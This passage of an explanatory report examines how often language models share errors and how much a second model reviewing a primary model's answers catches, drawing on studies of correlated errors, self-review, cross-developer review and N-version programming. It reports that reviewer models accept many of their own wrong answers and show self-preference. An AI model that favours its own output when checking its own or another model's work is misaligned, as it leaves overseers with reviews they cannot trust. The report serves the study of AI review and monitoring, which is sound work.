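Amazon's 21 judges had only slightly more effective votes than Kohli's nine, but their unanimous verdicts were much more reliable. An expert checked 100 of them and overturned none. The task was more clear-cut, since the judges only had to compare a statement with a short text. All 100 verdicts had also passed an extra check, because they matched the label assigned by the program that generated the text. The number of effective votes therefore can't show how far to trust a unanimous verdict on a new task.

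Correlations between pairs of models also can't show how often every model fails at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 developers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 were wrong on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, while a statistical model built from the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% amounts to only 17 problems, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger.

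### Hard questions and wrong labels

Models may share errors because some questions are hard or ambiguous. Kohli tested this by treating disagreement among the 100 people as a sign of difficulty. Kohli grouped the sentence pairs by difficulty and shuffled each judge's errors within the groups, which preserved the effect of difficulty but removed any other link between the judges. The mean correlation between judges' errors fell from 0.391 to 0.060, so difficulty measured this way explains only a small part of the overlap.

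Ambiguity still affects what counts as an error. If 55 people chose one label and 45 chose another, a judge that sides with the 45 counts as wrong, though its reading may be defensible. The best evidence that ambiguity doesn't fully explain the shared errors comes from the 179 sentence pairs on which at least 80% of people agreed. The nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes on those pairs.

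Kohli also estimated that a panel of ten people would count as 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes across three sets of sentences, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. This suggests that people's errors overlap less than models' do. However, Kohli drew the answers at random from each item's pool of 100, which treats all the people as interchangeable. More seriously, the majority defined the right answer, so a mistake that most people made could never count as a human error. That makes people look more independent than they are.

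Wrong labels are harder to rule out, and they matter more as models improve. Suppose that 3% of the labels on a set of two-option questions are wrong, and that two models make unrelated errors on 5% of the questions. On most of the mislabelled questions, both models give the true answer and are marked wrong, so their errors appear to have a correlation of 0.33. If the models instead err on 35% of the questions, the apparent correlation is only about 0.01.

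Faulty labels could therefore account for part of the apparent rise in shared errors among more accurate models. They can also inflate the rate of identical wrong answers, because when the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the true answer are counted as making the same mistake.

Hossain and colleagues checked their result by randomly reversing up to 10% of the labels, and the correlation moved only from 0.208 to 0.226. But they ran this check on the small open judges, which make so many errors that a few faulty labels hardly matter. If GPT, Claude and Grok truly erred independently on about 3% of the choices, faulty labels on 5% of the choices could by themselves produce a correlation of 0.56. The study gives no sign that 5% of the labels are faulty, but the check doesn't exclude it.

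Their control for difficulty is also weak. They used the small models' errors to estimate how hard each choice was, and controlling for this barely changed the correlation between frontier models. But the small models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with the frontier models' errors, so they are a poor measure of how hard a choice is for frontier models.

### Answers without options

Chatbot users rarely ask for a choice from a list, so evidence from open-ended answers is more relevant to review. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) gave 15 open models 529 questions that call for a rough numerical estimate and measured how many powers of ten each answer was too high or too low. Errors in single answers from two different models had a correlation of 0.59.

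All 15 models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. After the researchers corrected for this tendency, the models' average errors on each question still correlated at 0.60 to 0.69. An audit found possible faults in the answer key for 5.5% of the questions, but removing those questions made little difference. Faults in the answer key are therefore not the main explanation for the correlations, although these models were inaccurate enough that a few faults would have had little effect anyway.

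Kim and colleagues found a similar overlap when 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the differences between each model's ratings and the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. These ratings are subjective, so the models may share a standard that the human raters didn't apply.

Correlations are even higher in forecasting, but they overstate how often models make the same mistake. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about future events. The error is the forecast probability minus the outcome. If an event that deserved a 30% probability happens, all good forecasters have errors in the same direction, so they seem to share a mistake even though their forecasts were sound.

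Multiple-choice tests can also understate how often models lack the same knowledge, because a model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time. When Chen asked graduate-level science questions without options, every model tested was wrong on the same 12.7% of them, a higher share than in the multiple-choice version. A panel of five models graded these answers, so grading errors may account for some of the failures.

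### Why models share mistakes

Shared training data is the most obvious explanation. Developers train their models on much of the same public web, so a falsehood that is common there can end up in all of them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* lists this as a possible cause, along with similar later training and similar architecture, but doesn't test any of them. Fortuna and Bertalanič point out that correlated errors could also come from the questions themselves. Shared training data is a plausible cause, but the evidence for it in language models is indirect.

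Part of the overlap comes from models sharing a developer or family. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) trained classifiers to read truth judgments from 15 open models' activations. The classifiers' errors had an average correlation of 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. Chen found a smaller difference on a mix of benchmarks, with 0.53 within families and 0.46 across them. However, the three highest correlations among Kohli's judges were all between models from different families. The highest was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

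Some models may have a common origin that isn't public. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between the two.

Further training may also make models more alike. Developers usually take a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and train it further on example requests and responses. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose more steeply with accuracy among models that had this further training. In one comparison, the base version of Falcon3 had a similarity of 0.02 to 0.04 with Llama and Mistral models of similar size. Similarity between the further-trained versions was 0.16 to 0.17. This may be because developers used similar examples, but the study didn't test that.

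Hossain and colleagues tested one kind of later training more directly. They trained three small models with GRPO, a method that rewards preferred outputs, and the mean correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. But they used only about 200 examples and 100 training steps, far less than a commercial developer would, so the result doesn't rule out that later training can make models' errors more correlated.

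The evidence on architecture is mixed. Most language models use a design called the transformer, but Falcon3 has both a transformer version and one built on a different design, Mamba. Goel and colleagues concluded that architecture probably matters less than training, partly because the two Falcon3 versions resembled each other. Yet after further training, the Mamba version had a similarity of about 0.06 with Llama and Mistral, compared with 0.16 to 0.17 for the transformer version. One Mamba model is not enough to tell whether the design caused the difference.

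Tieman and Markou measured how well two models' responses to the same open-ended prompts compress together, which reflects shared patterns in the text. Pairs with fewer shared patterns also shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks tested, even when the pairs were equally accurate and their responses equally similar in meaning. The link was modest, with an average correlation of −0.22. It suggests that what models learn in training affects both their style and their errors, but it doesn't show which part of training is responsible.

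To test the effect of training data directly, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on different collections of text. The closest experiment, in *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021), compared pairs of image models whose training differed by increasing amounts, from just a new random starting point to a different dataset. The more the training differed, the more often only one of the two models was right. Language-model developers would find it hard to create the same variety because they all depend on much of the same public web.

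## How much do shared mistakes weaken a review?

Shared mistakes can multiply the number of errors that get past a reviewer. Suppose the primary model and the reviewer each get 10% of questions wrong. If their errors are unrelated, the reviewer is also wrong on 10% of the questions that the primary model gets wrong. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, it is wrong on 37% of them. That correlation is realistic, since Chen measured average correlations of 0.38 on a hard benchmark and 0.46 on a mix of easier ones among 15 models that included Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

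### Calculating the overlap

The calculation treats the reviewer as a model that answers the question itself and flags the draft if the two answers differ. Let *p1* be the primary model's error rate, *p2* the reviewer's error rate and *r* the correlation between their errors. The share of questions on which both are wrong is:

both wrong = *p1* × *p2* + *r* × √(*p1*(1 − *p1*) × *p2*(1 − *p2*))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance. With two error rates of 10%, it is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1% of questions. The second term is the overlap beyond chance, which correlation divides by the product of the two models' standard deviations, √(*p1*(1 − *p1*)) and √(*p2*(1 − *p2*)). In the example each standard deviation is 0.3, so a correlation of 0.3 adds 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%, for a total of 3.7%. Out of 1,000 questions, the primary model gets 100 wrong, and the reviewer is also wrong on 37 of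 those.

The share of questions that both models get wrong can't exceed the error rate of the more accurate model. If the primary model is wrong on 10% of questions and the reviewer on 5%, both can be wrong on at most 5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.5%, a tenth of that maximum, so the two error rates alone aren't enough to tell how much the errors overlap.

If two models have the same error rate *p* and their errors have correlation *r*, the reviewer shares *p* + *r*(1 − *p*) of the primary model's errors. As the models improve, *p* shrinks and this share approaches *r*. If both error rates fell from 10% to 1% and the correlation stayed at 0.3, the share would fall only from 37% to 31%, so the reviewer would catch a slightly larger fraction of the errors. Users would see far fewer errors, mainly because the primary model made fewer.

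### Wrong in different ways

A shared mistake hides an error only when both models accept the same false claim. If an answer says the 1904 Olympics were in Chicago instead of St. Louis, a reviewer that wrongly believes they were in London will still flag it.

The reviewer in the example would miss the full 37% of the primary model's errors if it only judged claims as true or false. On questions with many possible wrong answers, 37% is the most it would miss, because two wrong models can give different answers. If they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, as on the HELM leaderboard, the reviewer would miss about 22% of the primary model's errors.

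When a reviewer flags a wrong answer for the wrong reason, the flag protects users only if the product handles it well. Blocking the answer keeps the user from seeing "Chicago", but letting the reviewer rewrite it would replace "Chicago" with "London", which is also wrong.

### A more accurate reviewer or a more different one?

A company can reduce the overlap by choosing a reviewer whose errors are less correlated with the primary model's, or one that makes fewer errors. The table compares the two remedies for 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong. It assumes that when both models are wrong, they always give the same wrong answer. The correlations of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them are averages found by Gorbett and colleagues.

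| Reviewer | Errors missed | Errors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% error rate, correlation 0.36 | 42 | 58 | 58 |
| 10% error rate, correlation 0.26 | 33 | 67 | 67 |
| 5% error rate, correlation 0.36 | 29 | 71 | 21 |

Halving the reviewer's error rate lowers the share of answers both models get wrong from 4.2% to 2.9%. Making its errors less correlated with the primary model's lowers it to 3.3%. The two reviewers differ much more in false alarms. The less correlated reviewer makes as many mistakes as the original, but more of them fall on questions the primary model got right, so it catches nine more errors and raises nine more false alarms.

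The comparison favors the more accurate reviewer in one respect, because more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes. If the correlation rose above about 0.43, the reviewer with the 5% error rate would miss more errors than the less correlated one, though it would still raise far fewer false alarms. A reviewer with half the error rate may also be more expensive or may not exist, whereas switching to another developer's model could cost nothing extra.

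Reducing the correlation between the two models' errors matters more when both models are accurate. If each model is wrong 20% of the time, cutting the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the share of questions both get wrong from 9.8% to 8.2%, while halving the reviewer's error rate lowers it to 6.3%. If each is wrong 1% of the time, that share starts at 0.37%. The same cut in correlation lowers it to 0.27%, and halving the reviewer's error rate lowers it to 0.26%.

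### Programs that failed together

Software engineers faced this problem decades before language models. To make critical software safer, some had separate teams write the same program and then compared the outputs. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much. This arrangement offers no protection when both programs produce the same wrong output, and the same is true of a reviewer that blocks an answer only when it disagrees.

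Safety calculations often assumed that separately written programs would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), using 27 programs written by students at two American universities. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Every program gave correct results on more than 99% of a million random tests, and six never failed.

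In Knight and Leveson's experiment, two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have led to about 127 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed. About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and all the common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed affected programs from both universities. For example, four programmers had assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which was untrue at the precision the programs used.

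Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already proposed a theory of why this happens. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, explain that some inputs are harder than others for every programmer. The chance that two programs both fail is then the average failure rate squared, plus the variance of the failure rate across inputs.

The same reasoning applies to language models. Suppose 90% of questions are easy and 10% are hard, and two models each get 5% of the easy questions and 55% of the hard ones wrong. If their errors are otherwise independent, each model is wrong on 10% of all questions and both are wrong on 3.25%, so difficulty alone gives their errors a correlation of 0.25.

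The theory also suggests that developing programs by different methods could reduce shared failures, since what is hard for one program may be easy for another. Their failures could even coincide less often than they would by chance. A reviewer that looks up the answer might differ more in method from the model it checks than one that relies on its memory.

Critics of Knight and Leveson's experiment argued that only similar wrong outputs can mislead a system that follows the majority. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the system can't do its job if most of the programs fail, even in different ways. The critics' argument applies to AI review if the product can withhold an answer. If it has to give one, Knight and Leveson are right.

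The reply also shows that redundancy helped despite the shared failures. A single program failed on average about 700 tests per million, and a majority vote of three failed about 40. If the failures had been independent, the vote would have failed about one test per million.

AI-written programs also share mistakes. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave Knight and Leveson's specification to AI coding agents and obtained 48 programs that passed the entry test. At least two programs failed on the same test in 429 of a million tests, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Many programs, written by different agents in different programming languages, made the same mistake of using the circle through three points when the specification required the smallest circle containing them.

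Combining three programs by majority vote cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. However, one very poor program accounts for more than half of the 387, and a vote removes failures that occur in only one program. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 tests, because at least two members shared those failures.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) measured how much shared failures reduce the benefit of voting among programs. They used 12 models to write programs for 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain.

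### Fifteen models judge the same claims

Gorbett and colleagues made the most direct measurement of false agreement on factual claims. They tested 15 open models, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, on five datasets covering short factual statements, common misconceptions, questions about a passage, whether one text implies another, and whether a film review is positive. They compared the models in pairs on each dataset, which gave 498 results.

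Each model judged the same fixed claims separately, and none reviewed another's answer, so the results don't show how often a reviewer would miss another model's errors. Gorbett and colleagues suggest that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's writing. The models also gave their verdicts without first reasoning or searching, which many commercial reviewers can do.

The researchers obtained each verdict in two ways. They measured the probability that the model would answer "Yes" when asked whether the claim was true, and they trained probes, simple classifiers that extract a verdict from the model's activations. They report false agreement as a share of false claims, so *p1* and *p2* in the formula become the shares of false claims that each model accepts.

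With the models' own answers, both models in the average pair accepted 30.2% of the false claims. Much of this came from the models' tendency to answer "Yes". Two models that each accept 60% of false claims must both accept at least 20% of them, however different the models are. After the researchers adjusted the cutoff so that the answers accepted as many claims as the probes did, the rate of shared false acceptance was 13.3%, compared with 9.1% for the probes.

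The probes did better because they were more accurate. The overlap expected by chance was 5.4% of false claims for the probes and 9.3% for the answers, while the overlap beyond chance was almost the same, at 3.7% and 4.0%. Reading activations therefore didn't make the models' errors more independent. The comparison also favours the probes because they were trained on labelled examples. They helped most on common misconceptions, where false agreement fell from 21.0% to 10.2%, but did slightly worse than the answers on questions about a passage.

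Pairing models from different families did little to reduce false agreement, which was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them, despite the lower correlation across families. With a second type of probe, false agreement was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%). Two families had only one model each, and these weaker models could appear only in cross-family pairs. Without these models, the difference was still about one percentage point with the first probe, and there was none with the second.

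Individual pairs varied far more, from 0.5% to 29%. The pair with the least correlated errors was not always the best choice. On the short factual statements, its false agreement was 4.9%, compared with 0.6% for the best pair, because its models were weaker.

These results may understate the value of using different models in a product with a low error rate. The probes' average error rates were around 20%, and chance accounted for about half of their false agreement. For two models with 1% error rates and a correlation of 0.36, chance would account for less than 3% of the false agreement, so reducing the correlation would remove a larger share of it.

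### Testing a claim and its opposite

Measuring false agreement normally requires knowing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues also devised a test that doesn't require this. They pair a claim with its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger", and have each model judge the two separately. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two models each accept both, they have accepted the same false claim.

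Counting these cases gives a minimum for false agreement, which the paper calls the "consistency floor". Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10. In six of the 10, both models also accept the true claim, so the test detects six shared errors. In the other four, both models reject the true claim, so their answers are consistent and the test misses the errors.

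A better analysis of the same answers could not find those four errors without some assumption about which claims are true. If sixty-one really were larger than seventy-two, the models' answers would look the same and would be correct. Likewise, two models that had both learned the false claim that Chicago hosted the 1904 Olympics would accept it, reject its opposite, and pass the test.

The test therefore reveals less about models that answer consistently. After the adjustment for saying "Yes", it proved 30% to 78% of the false agreement in the models' answers, depending on the dataset. The range was 5% to 77% for the probes, which had trained on both claims in each pair. A high result is good evidence against pairing two models, but their errors may not be independent even if the result is low.

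A company would also have to write an opposite for each of its own claims, and mistakes in these opposites would spoil the result. If both claims in a pair were true, two models that correctly accepted both would appear to share an error.

### Finding the errors that both models accept

The consistency floor gives a minimum number of shared errors but doesn't find the rest. Gorbett and colleagues therefore trained a detector on both models' activations to rank the claims that both probes accepted, from most to least suspicious. On unseen claims from a dataset it had trained on, the detector ranked a random false claim above a random true one about 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure fell to 64–66% on datasets it had not trained on.

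If people checked the 10% of jointly accepted factual statements that the detector ranked most suspicious, they would find 78% of the false agreements with a detector trained on the same dataset, but only 38% with one trained on the other datasets. For some pairs of models, the detector did worse than guessing on new data, so it would have directed people away from the false claims.

Using both models' activations also had no benefit over using the better model's alone. Probes trained to separate true claims from false ones ranked the claims correctly about 90% of the time, more often than the detector built to find shared errors. The detector seems to have worked by recognising signs of error within each model rather than by comparing the two.

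A simpler score needs no training beyond the probes themselves. It ranks a claim as more suspicious when the less certain of the two probes barely accepted it. Depending on the type of probe, this ranked the claims correctly 71% or 77% of the time, better than the detector did on new datasets. A company with access to activations could use the score to send barely accepted claims to a search or a person, even when both models agree.

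## Does a reviewer from another developer catch more?

A reviewer from another developer usually catches more than a model reviewing its own answers, but the reviewer's ability and the evidence it can consult seem to matter more than who developed it. Microsoft says it has Claude review GPT's drafts in Critique because different models have different blind spots, but it hasn't tested this publicly by comparing Claude's reviews with GPT's reviews of its own drafts. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families reduced false agreement only slightly.

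A second model can also catch more mistakes for reasons unrelated to blind spots. It may be a better reviewer, find new evidence, or benefit from working in a new session without the conversation that produced the draft. A second pass by any model might also have caught the same mistakes.

| Possible reason for the gain | Comparison that would test it |
|---|---|
| Different blind spots | The same model against an equally capable model from another developer |
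| A stronger reviewer | A weaker and a stronger reviewer, both unrelated to the primary model |
| A fresh context | The same model in a new session and in the original conversation |
| New evidence | The same reviewer with and without a search or documents |
| A second pass | Two reviews by one model against one review |

Most experiments change several of these at once.

### Measuring what a reviewer adds

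In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), Lu, Teehan and colleagues tested 37 open models on nine benchmarks covering logic puzzles, mathematics, common sense and factual knowledge. Each model answered the questions, and models then reviewed their own and one another's answers. A reviewer saw the question and the answer, reasoned step by step without an answer key or search, and marked the answer correct or incorrect.

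The researchers scored each pair of models by "verifier gain":

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

Suppose a primary model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. One reviewer accepts 54 of the right answers and 12 of the wrong ones, so 82% of the answers it accepts are right, a gain of 22 points. Another accepts 57 of the right answers and 28 of the wrong ones, so 67% of the answers it accepts are right, a gain of 7 points. The second reviewer has a lower false alarm rate, 5% against 10%, but it misses 70% of the errors, compared with 30% for the first.

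Verifier gain predicts how much accuracy would improve if a product kept requesting new drafts until the reviewer accepted one. In the earlier example of a hard question, review raised the share of right answers from 20% to 44%, a gain of 24 points. Lu and colleagues checked the prediction on 144 pairs of models. It matched the real improvement more closely when they allowed ten attempts than three.

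A reviewer that accepts every answer has a verifier gain of zero, however often its verdicts are right. But verifier gain doesn't measure how many correct answers the reviewer rejects, which matters in a product that blocks rejected answers instead of retrying. The gain is also limited to 5 percentage points if the primary model is already right 95% of the time.

### Why strong models accept their own mistakes

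Lu and colleagues found that gains were smallest when models reviewed their own answers, slightly larger when they reviewed answers from other models in their family, and largest when they reviewed answers from other families. More accurate models gave more accurate verdicts overall, but they also accepted a larger share of the wrong answers written by themselves or other models in their family. They accepted a slightly smaller share of the wrong answers from other families.

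This makes sense if a strong model's remaining errors are mostly ones it can't detect itself. A strong model makes fewer slips that it might catch on a second look than a weak model does, so a larger share of its wrong answers comes from false beliefs or flawed methods, which it is likely to apply again when it reviews.

Two of the study's results support this explanation. Reviewers accepted more wrong answers from models whose written solutions resembled their own, both within families and across them. Qwen3 and the DeepSeek models, which often checked their work while answering, gained almost nothing from reviewing it again. The researchers detected this checking by searching for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", which appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of those from the DeepSeek models, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Counting phrases is a crude way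 to detect checking, and a pattern across four families can't establish the cause.

Some of the apparent advantage of cross-family review over self-review may also come from reviewing easier mistakes. A strong model reviewing itself has to catch a strong model's errors, while its cross-family score averages over many models, some of them much weaker. *Variation in Verification* found that weaker models' errors are easier to catch.

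Lu and colleagues' term "cross-family" can cover two models from the same developer, because they treat Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as separate families although Alibaba developed both. The DeepSeek models in the test are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on the output of its own R1 model. Three of the four families in the main comparison therefore have Qwen origins. The results support choosing a reviewer that reasons differently, whether or not it comes from another developer.

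Review helped most with mathematics and logic, and less with tests of factual knowledge. A reviewer can check a completed Sudoku by looking for repeated digits, which is much easier than solving the puzzle. But checking from memory which city hosted the Olympics requires the same fact that the primary model needed to answer.

### Six models judge one another's errors

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared self-review with review by other models while accounting for how convincing each model's errors were. Six small open models answered questions, such as which organ looks abnormal, about medical images from five datasets. The researchers collected 20,394 wrong answers and had all six models judge each one, producing 122,364 verdicts. The reviewer judged each answer in a fresh context and could not see which model had written it.

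All six models were more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors. After adjustment for reviewers that accept almost anything and for models whose errors every reviewer tends to accept, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the reviewer had written it. At those odds, a reviewer that accepted 60% of comparable errors by other models would accept between 78% and 93% of its own.

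Starting a fresh context and hiding who wrote the answer were therefore not enough to make self-review independent. The study doesn't show that the reviewer must come from a different developer, because it compared each model with the five others regardless of who made them, and two of the six, Gemma 4 and MedGemma, are from Google. The models were also small and the task was hard. They accepted about seven in ten of their own wrong answers, and frontier models would probably do much better.

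Jin and colleagues then tested whether the draft had misled the reviewer. They hid the wrong answer and had the same model solve the problem again. The new answer matched the old one or was compatible with it in 79% of cases. In a detailed follow-up of 1,503 wrong answers, only 8% of the new answers were right. Comparing a draft with a second, independent answer from the same model therefore gives little protection against error.

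Repeating the review didn't help either. Over five rounds in which the models used their own verdicts to revise their answers, average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%.

The researchers' method, MirageCheck, got better results by narrowing the question, and it needs no second model. The model proposes a rival answer and names a visual detail that would distinguish it from the draft. It then looks for that detail in a fresh context, without seeing either answer, and uses what it observed to choose between them. Averaged across the datasets, the miss rate fell from 73% to 40%, but the published averages imply that the false alarm rate rose from about 16% to 38%. Balanced accuracy, which counts both kinds of error equally, improved only from 55.5% to 61.2%.

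In a small experiment with 40 images, extra evidence helped reviewers only when it settled the claim they were checking. Five models checked claims about whether something was on the left or right of an image, or in its upper or lower half. Their verdicts were correct in 48% of attempts with no extra fact, 57% with a coordinate that settled the claim, and 44% with a true coordinate that didn't, such as an object's vertical position when the claim was about left and right.

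### Do models prefer their own answers?

A model might also accept its own mistakes because it favours its own writing, a tendency researchers call "self-preference". Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that language models recognise and favour text they generated themselves.

Self-preference can be justified, since a model's own answer may be the better one. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) calls a model's preference for its own summary legitimate if independent judges agree with it and illegitimate if they prefer the other summary. To make a similar correction, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts independent judges' scores from the scores a model gives its own answers. It still found some self-preference, though less in larger models. Rewriting different models' answers in a uniform style reduced the bias, which suggests that models partly respond to familiar wording.

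A judge may also choose its own wrong answer because it can't tell which answer is right. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) accounts for this with a baseline built from models of similar ability. This correction removed almost 99% of the apparent self-preference on MATH500, a mathematics test. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, seven of 11 models still showed significant self-preference, so poor judgment doesn't fully explain self-preference on factual questions.

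The models Jin and colleagues tested preferred their own answers whether those answers were right or wrong, but on average the preference was 7 points stronger when the answer was wrong. The difference ranged from 26 points for Gemma 4 to −7 for Phi-4, whose result was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. General favouritism would raise acceptance of right and wrong answers alike, so something else, such as a shared blind spot, probably also contributes to their acceptance of errors.

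### One second opinion or two?

A company with the budget for two reviews of each answer could have the primary model do both in fresh sessions, or give one to another developer's model. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared these options using 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6: ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Claude planted 150 errors, five in each piece, of which one was factual. Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash then reviewed the work in 900 sessions.

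The table gives the main comparisons. One of GPT's sessions failed, so the comparison with two GPT reviews leaves out one piece of work.

| Reviews | Work reviewed | Planted errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude twice | 30 pieces | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Claude and GPT-5.4 | 30 pieces | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
| GPT-5.4 twice | 29 pieces | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |
| Claude and GPT-5.4 | 29 pieces | 82 of 145 (56.6%) |

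Adding GPT's review to one Claude review found 29 more errors, while adding a second Claude review found only eight more. The mixed pair led two Claude reviews by 14 points (95% interval about 7 to 22). It led two GPT reviews by only 4 points (95% interval −2 to 10), so that lead could be zero. The experiment can't establish whether GPT helped because it differs from Claude or because it was the better reviewer.

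Single-review results suggest that the reviewing model's strength matters. GPT-5.4 found 58% of the planted factual errors, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude each found 48%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest of the four, found 35%. Neither Gemini model did better than Claude, despite coming from another developer. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because GPT and Gemini saw the original request in these sessions, while Claude's fresh sessions didn't include it.

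Using a fresh session made little difference by itself. Song scored each review by combining the share of planted errors it found with the share of its flags that matched a planted error. Claude scored 28.6 in a fresh session and 27.1 in the original conversation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When asked to check again in the same conversation, it scored 21.7.

The study has several weaknesses. Song, its only author, excluded one run of Claude's reviews in the original conversation because most of that run's findings appeared word for word in the script that had written its files. The remaining Claude reviews have no raw output to check. A program matched flags to planted errors by comparing them with Korean descriptions, but 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the first run were in English, so the program may have undercounted the errors Claude found. Across all combinations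 of runs, the mixed pairs found 45–57% of the errors and the Claude pairs found 30–43%. The headline figures are the top of each range, but even the worst mixed pair did better than the best Claude pair.

The planted errors also limit what the experiment can show about blind spots. Claude inserted them deliberately, so they weren't mistakes it had failed to recognise. It might do worse at catching errors it had made unknowingly, such as those that come from a false belief the reviewer shares with the primary model.

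Song also reanalysed published verdicts on 649 faulty answers by GPT-4 and Llama 2 in which the models had made the errors themselves. Replacing one of two same-model reviews with a review by Claude 3 Opus increased the share of faulty answers caught by only 0.5 percentage points, with an interval from −1.2 to 2.2. These were early-2024 models, so the result may not apply to current pairs, but it doesn't support a large benefit from mixing models.

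A different reviewer also has its own gaps in knowledge. Song attributed 187 of the 1,995 false flags by GPT and Gemini (9%) to such gaps. In most of these, the reviewer claimed that a real feature or tool didn't exist. A reviewer with older training data could raise the same kind of false alarm about any recent event.

### Different families, same verdicts

Models from different families can also misread the same evidence in the same way. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), several models judged claims from a fixed set of evidence. A Qwen model with 27 billion parameters and a Gemma model were both wrong on 124 claims, and they gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them. Their errors overlapped more than those of any other pair, including Qwen models of different sizes. This was a single run, but it fits Kim and colleagues' finding that a model's accuracy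 can predict shared errors better than its developer does.

In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a panel of models from other families chose among answers that DeepSeek-V3.2 had written to the same question. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, the panel's choices were right 6.6 percentage points more often than DeepSeek's most frequent answer. The panel also beat a single-model reviewer on all seven benchmarks. The other models evidently contributed something that more answers from DeepSeek did not, but because the panel combined several models, the result can't show what one of them would add as a reviewer.

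### The case for the same model with better tools

A company that already uses the strongest available model may not find an equally good reviewer from another developer. *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a model can improve its own work when it has source files, tools and separate fresh contexts. The study used Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 on five benchmarks of office work and coding. Each model made ten attempts at every task and then reviewed them.

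VeriHarness divides the review into three jobs, each with its own context. One is to compare the attempts and check the files wherever they disagree. Another is to try to disprove claims that all ten attempts agree on. The last is to weigh the findings, choose the best attempt and correct it. The table gives average scores across the five benchmarks.

| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
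|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no review | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Model reads ten attempts and picks one | 47.3 | 50.6 |
| Same, with files and tools | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| VeriHarness picks one | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| VeriHarness picks one and corrects it | 53.4 | 56.1 |

Reading the attempts and picking one barely helped. Access to files and tools added one or two points, and VeriHarness roughly doubled the gain from picking. A method that compared attempts criterion by criterion without opening the files also improved results, scoring 49.5 and 51.2. Picking well seems to have required both the evidence and a procedure for deciding what to check.

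Zhang and colleagues give an example of how a model can correct itself without new knowledge. Three attempts report a company's revenue, two using the figure from a draft report and one using the figure from the final version. This disagreement prompts the reviewer to check which document is current. All three attempts also give the figure in US dollars, but the source file is in euros. Because they agree on the currency, the reviewer finds this error only by testing a claim that all three attempts share.

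Shared errors remained the main weakness. On one benchmark, when all ten Claude attempts agreed on a value, it was wrong 34% of the time. Picking one of the attempts gained only 0.6 points on tasks where they gave the same answer, compared with 6.1 points where they differed. In about 70% of the shared errors that survived review, the reviewer had checked a correct intermediate result, but the mistake was in a later step.

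A model from another developer might have looked at the later step, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test one. Their results show that same-model review can be useful, but not whether it works as well as cross-model review. Most chatbots also don't write ten drafts of each answer. Ordinary questions don't come with a folder of source files, so a reviewer would have to find its own evidence, usually by searching the web.

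### When a second opinion is not verification

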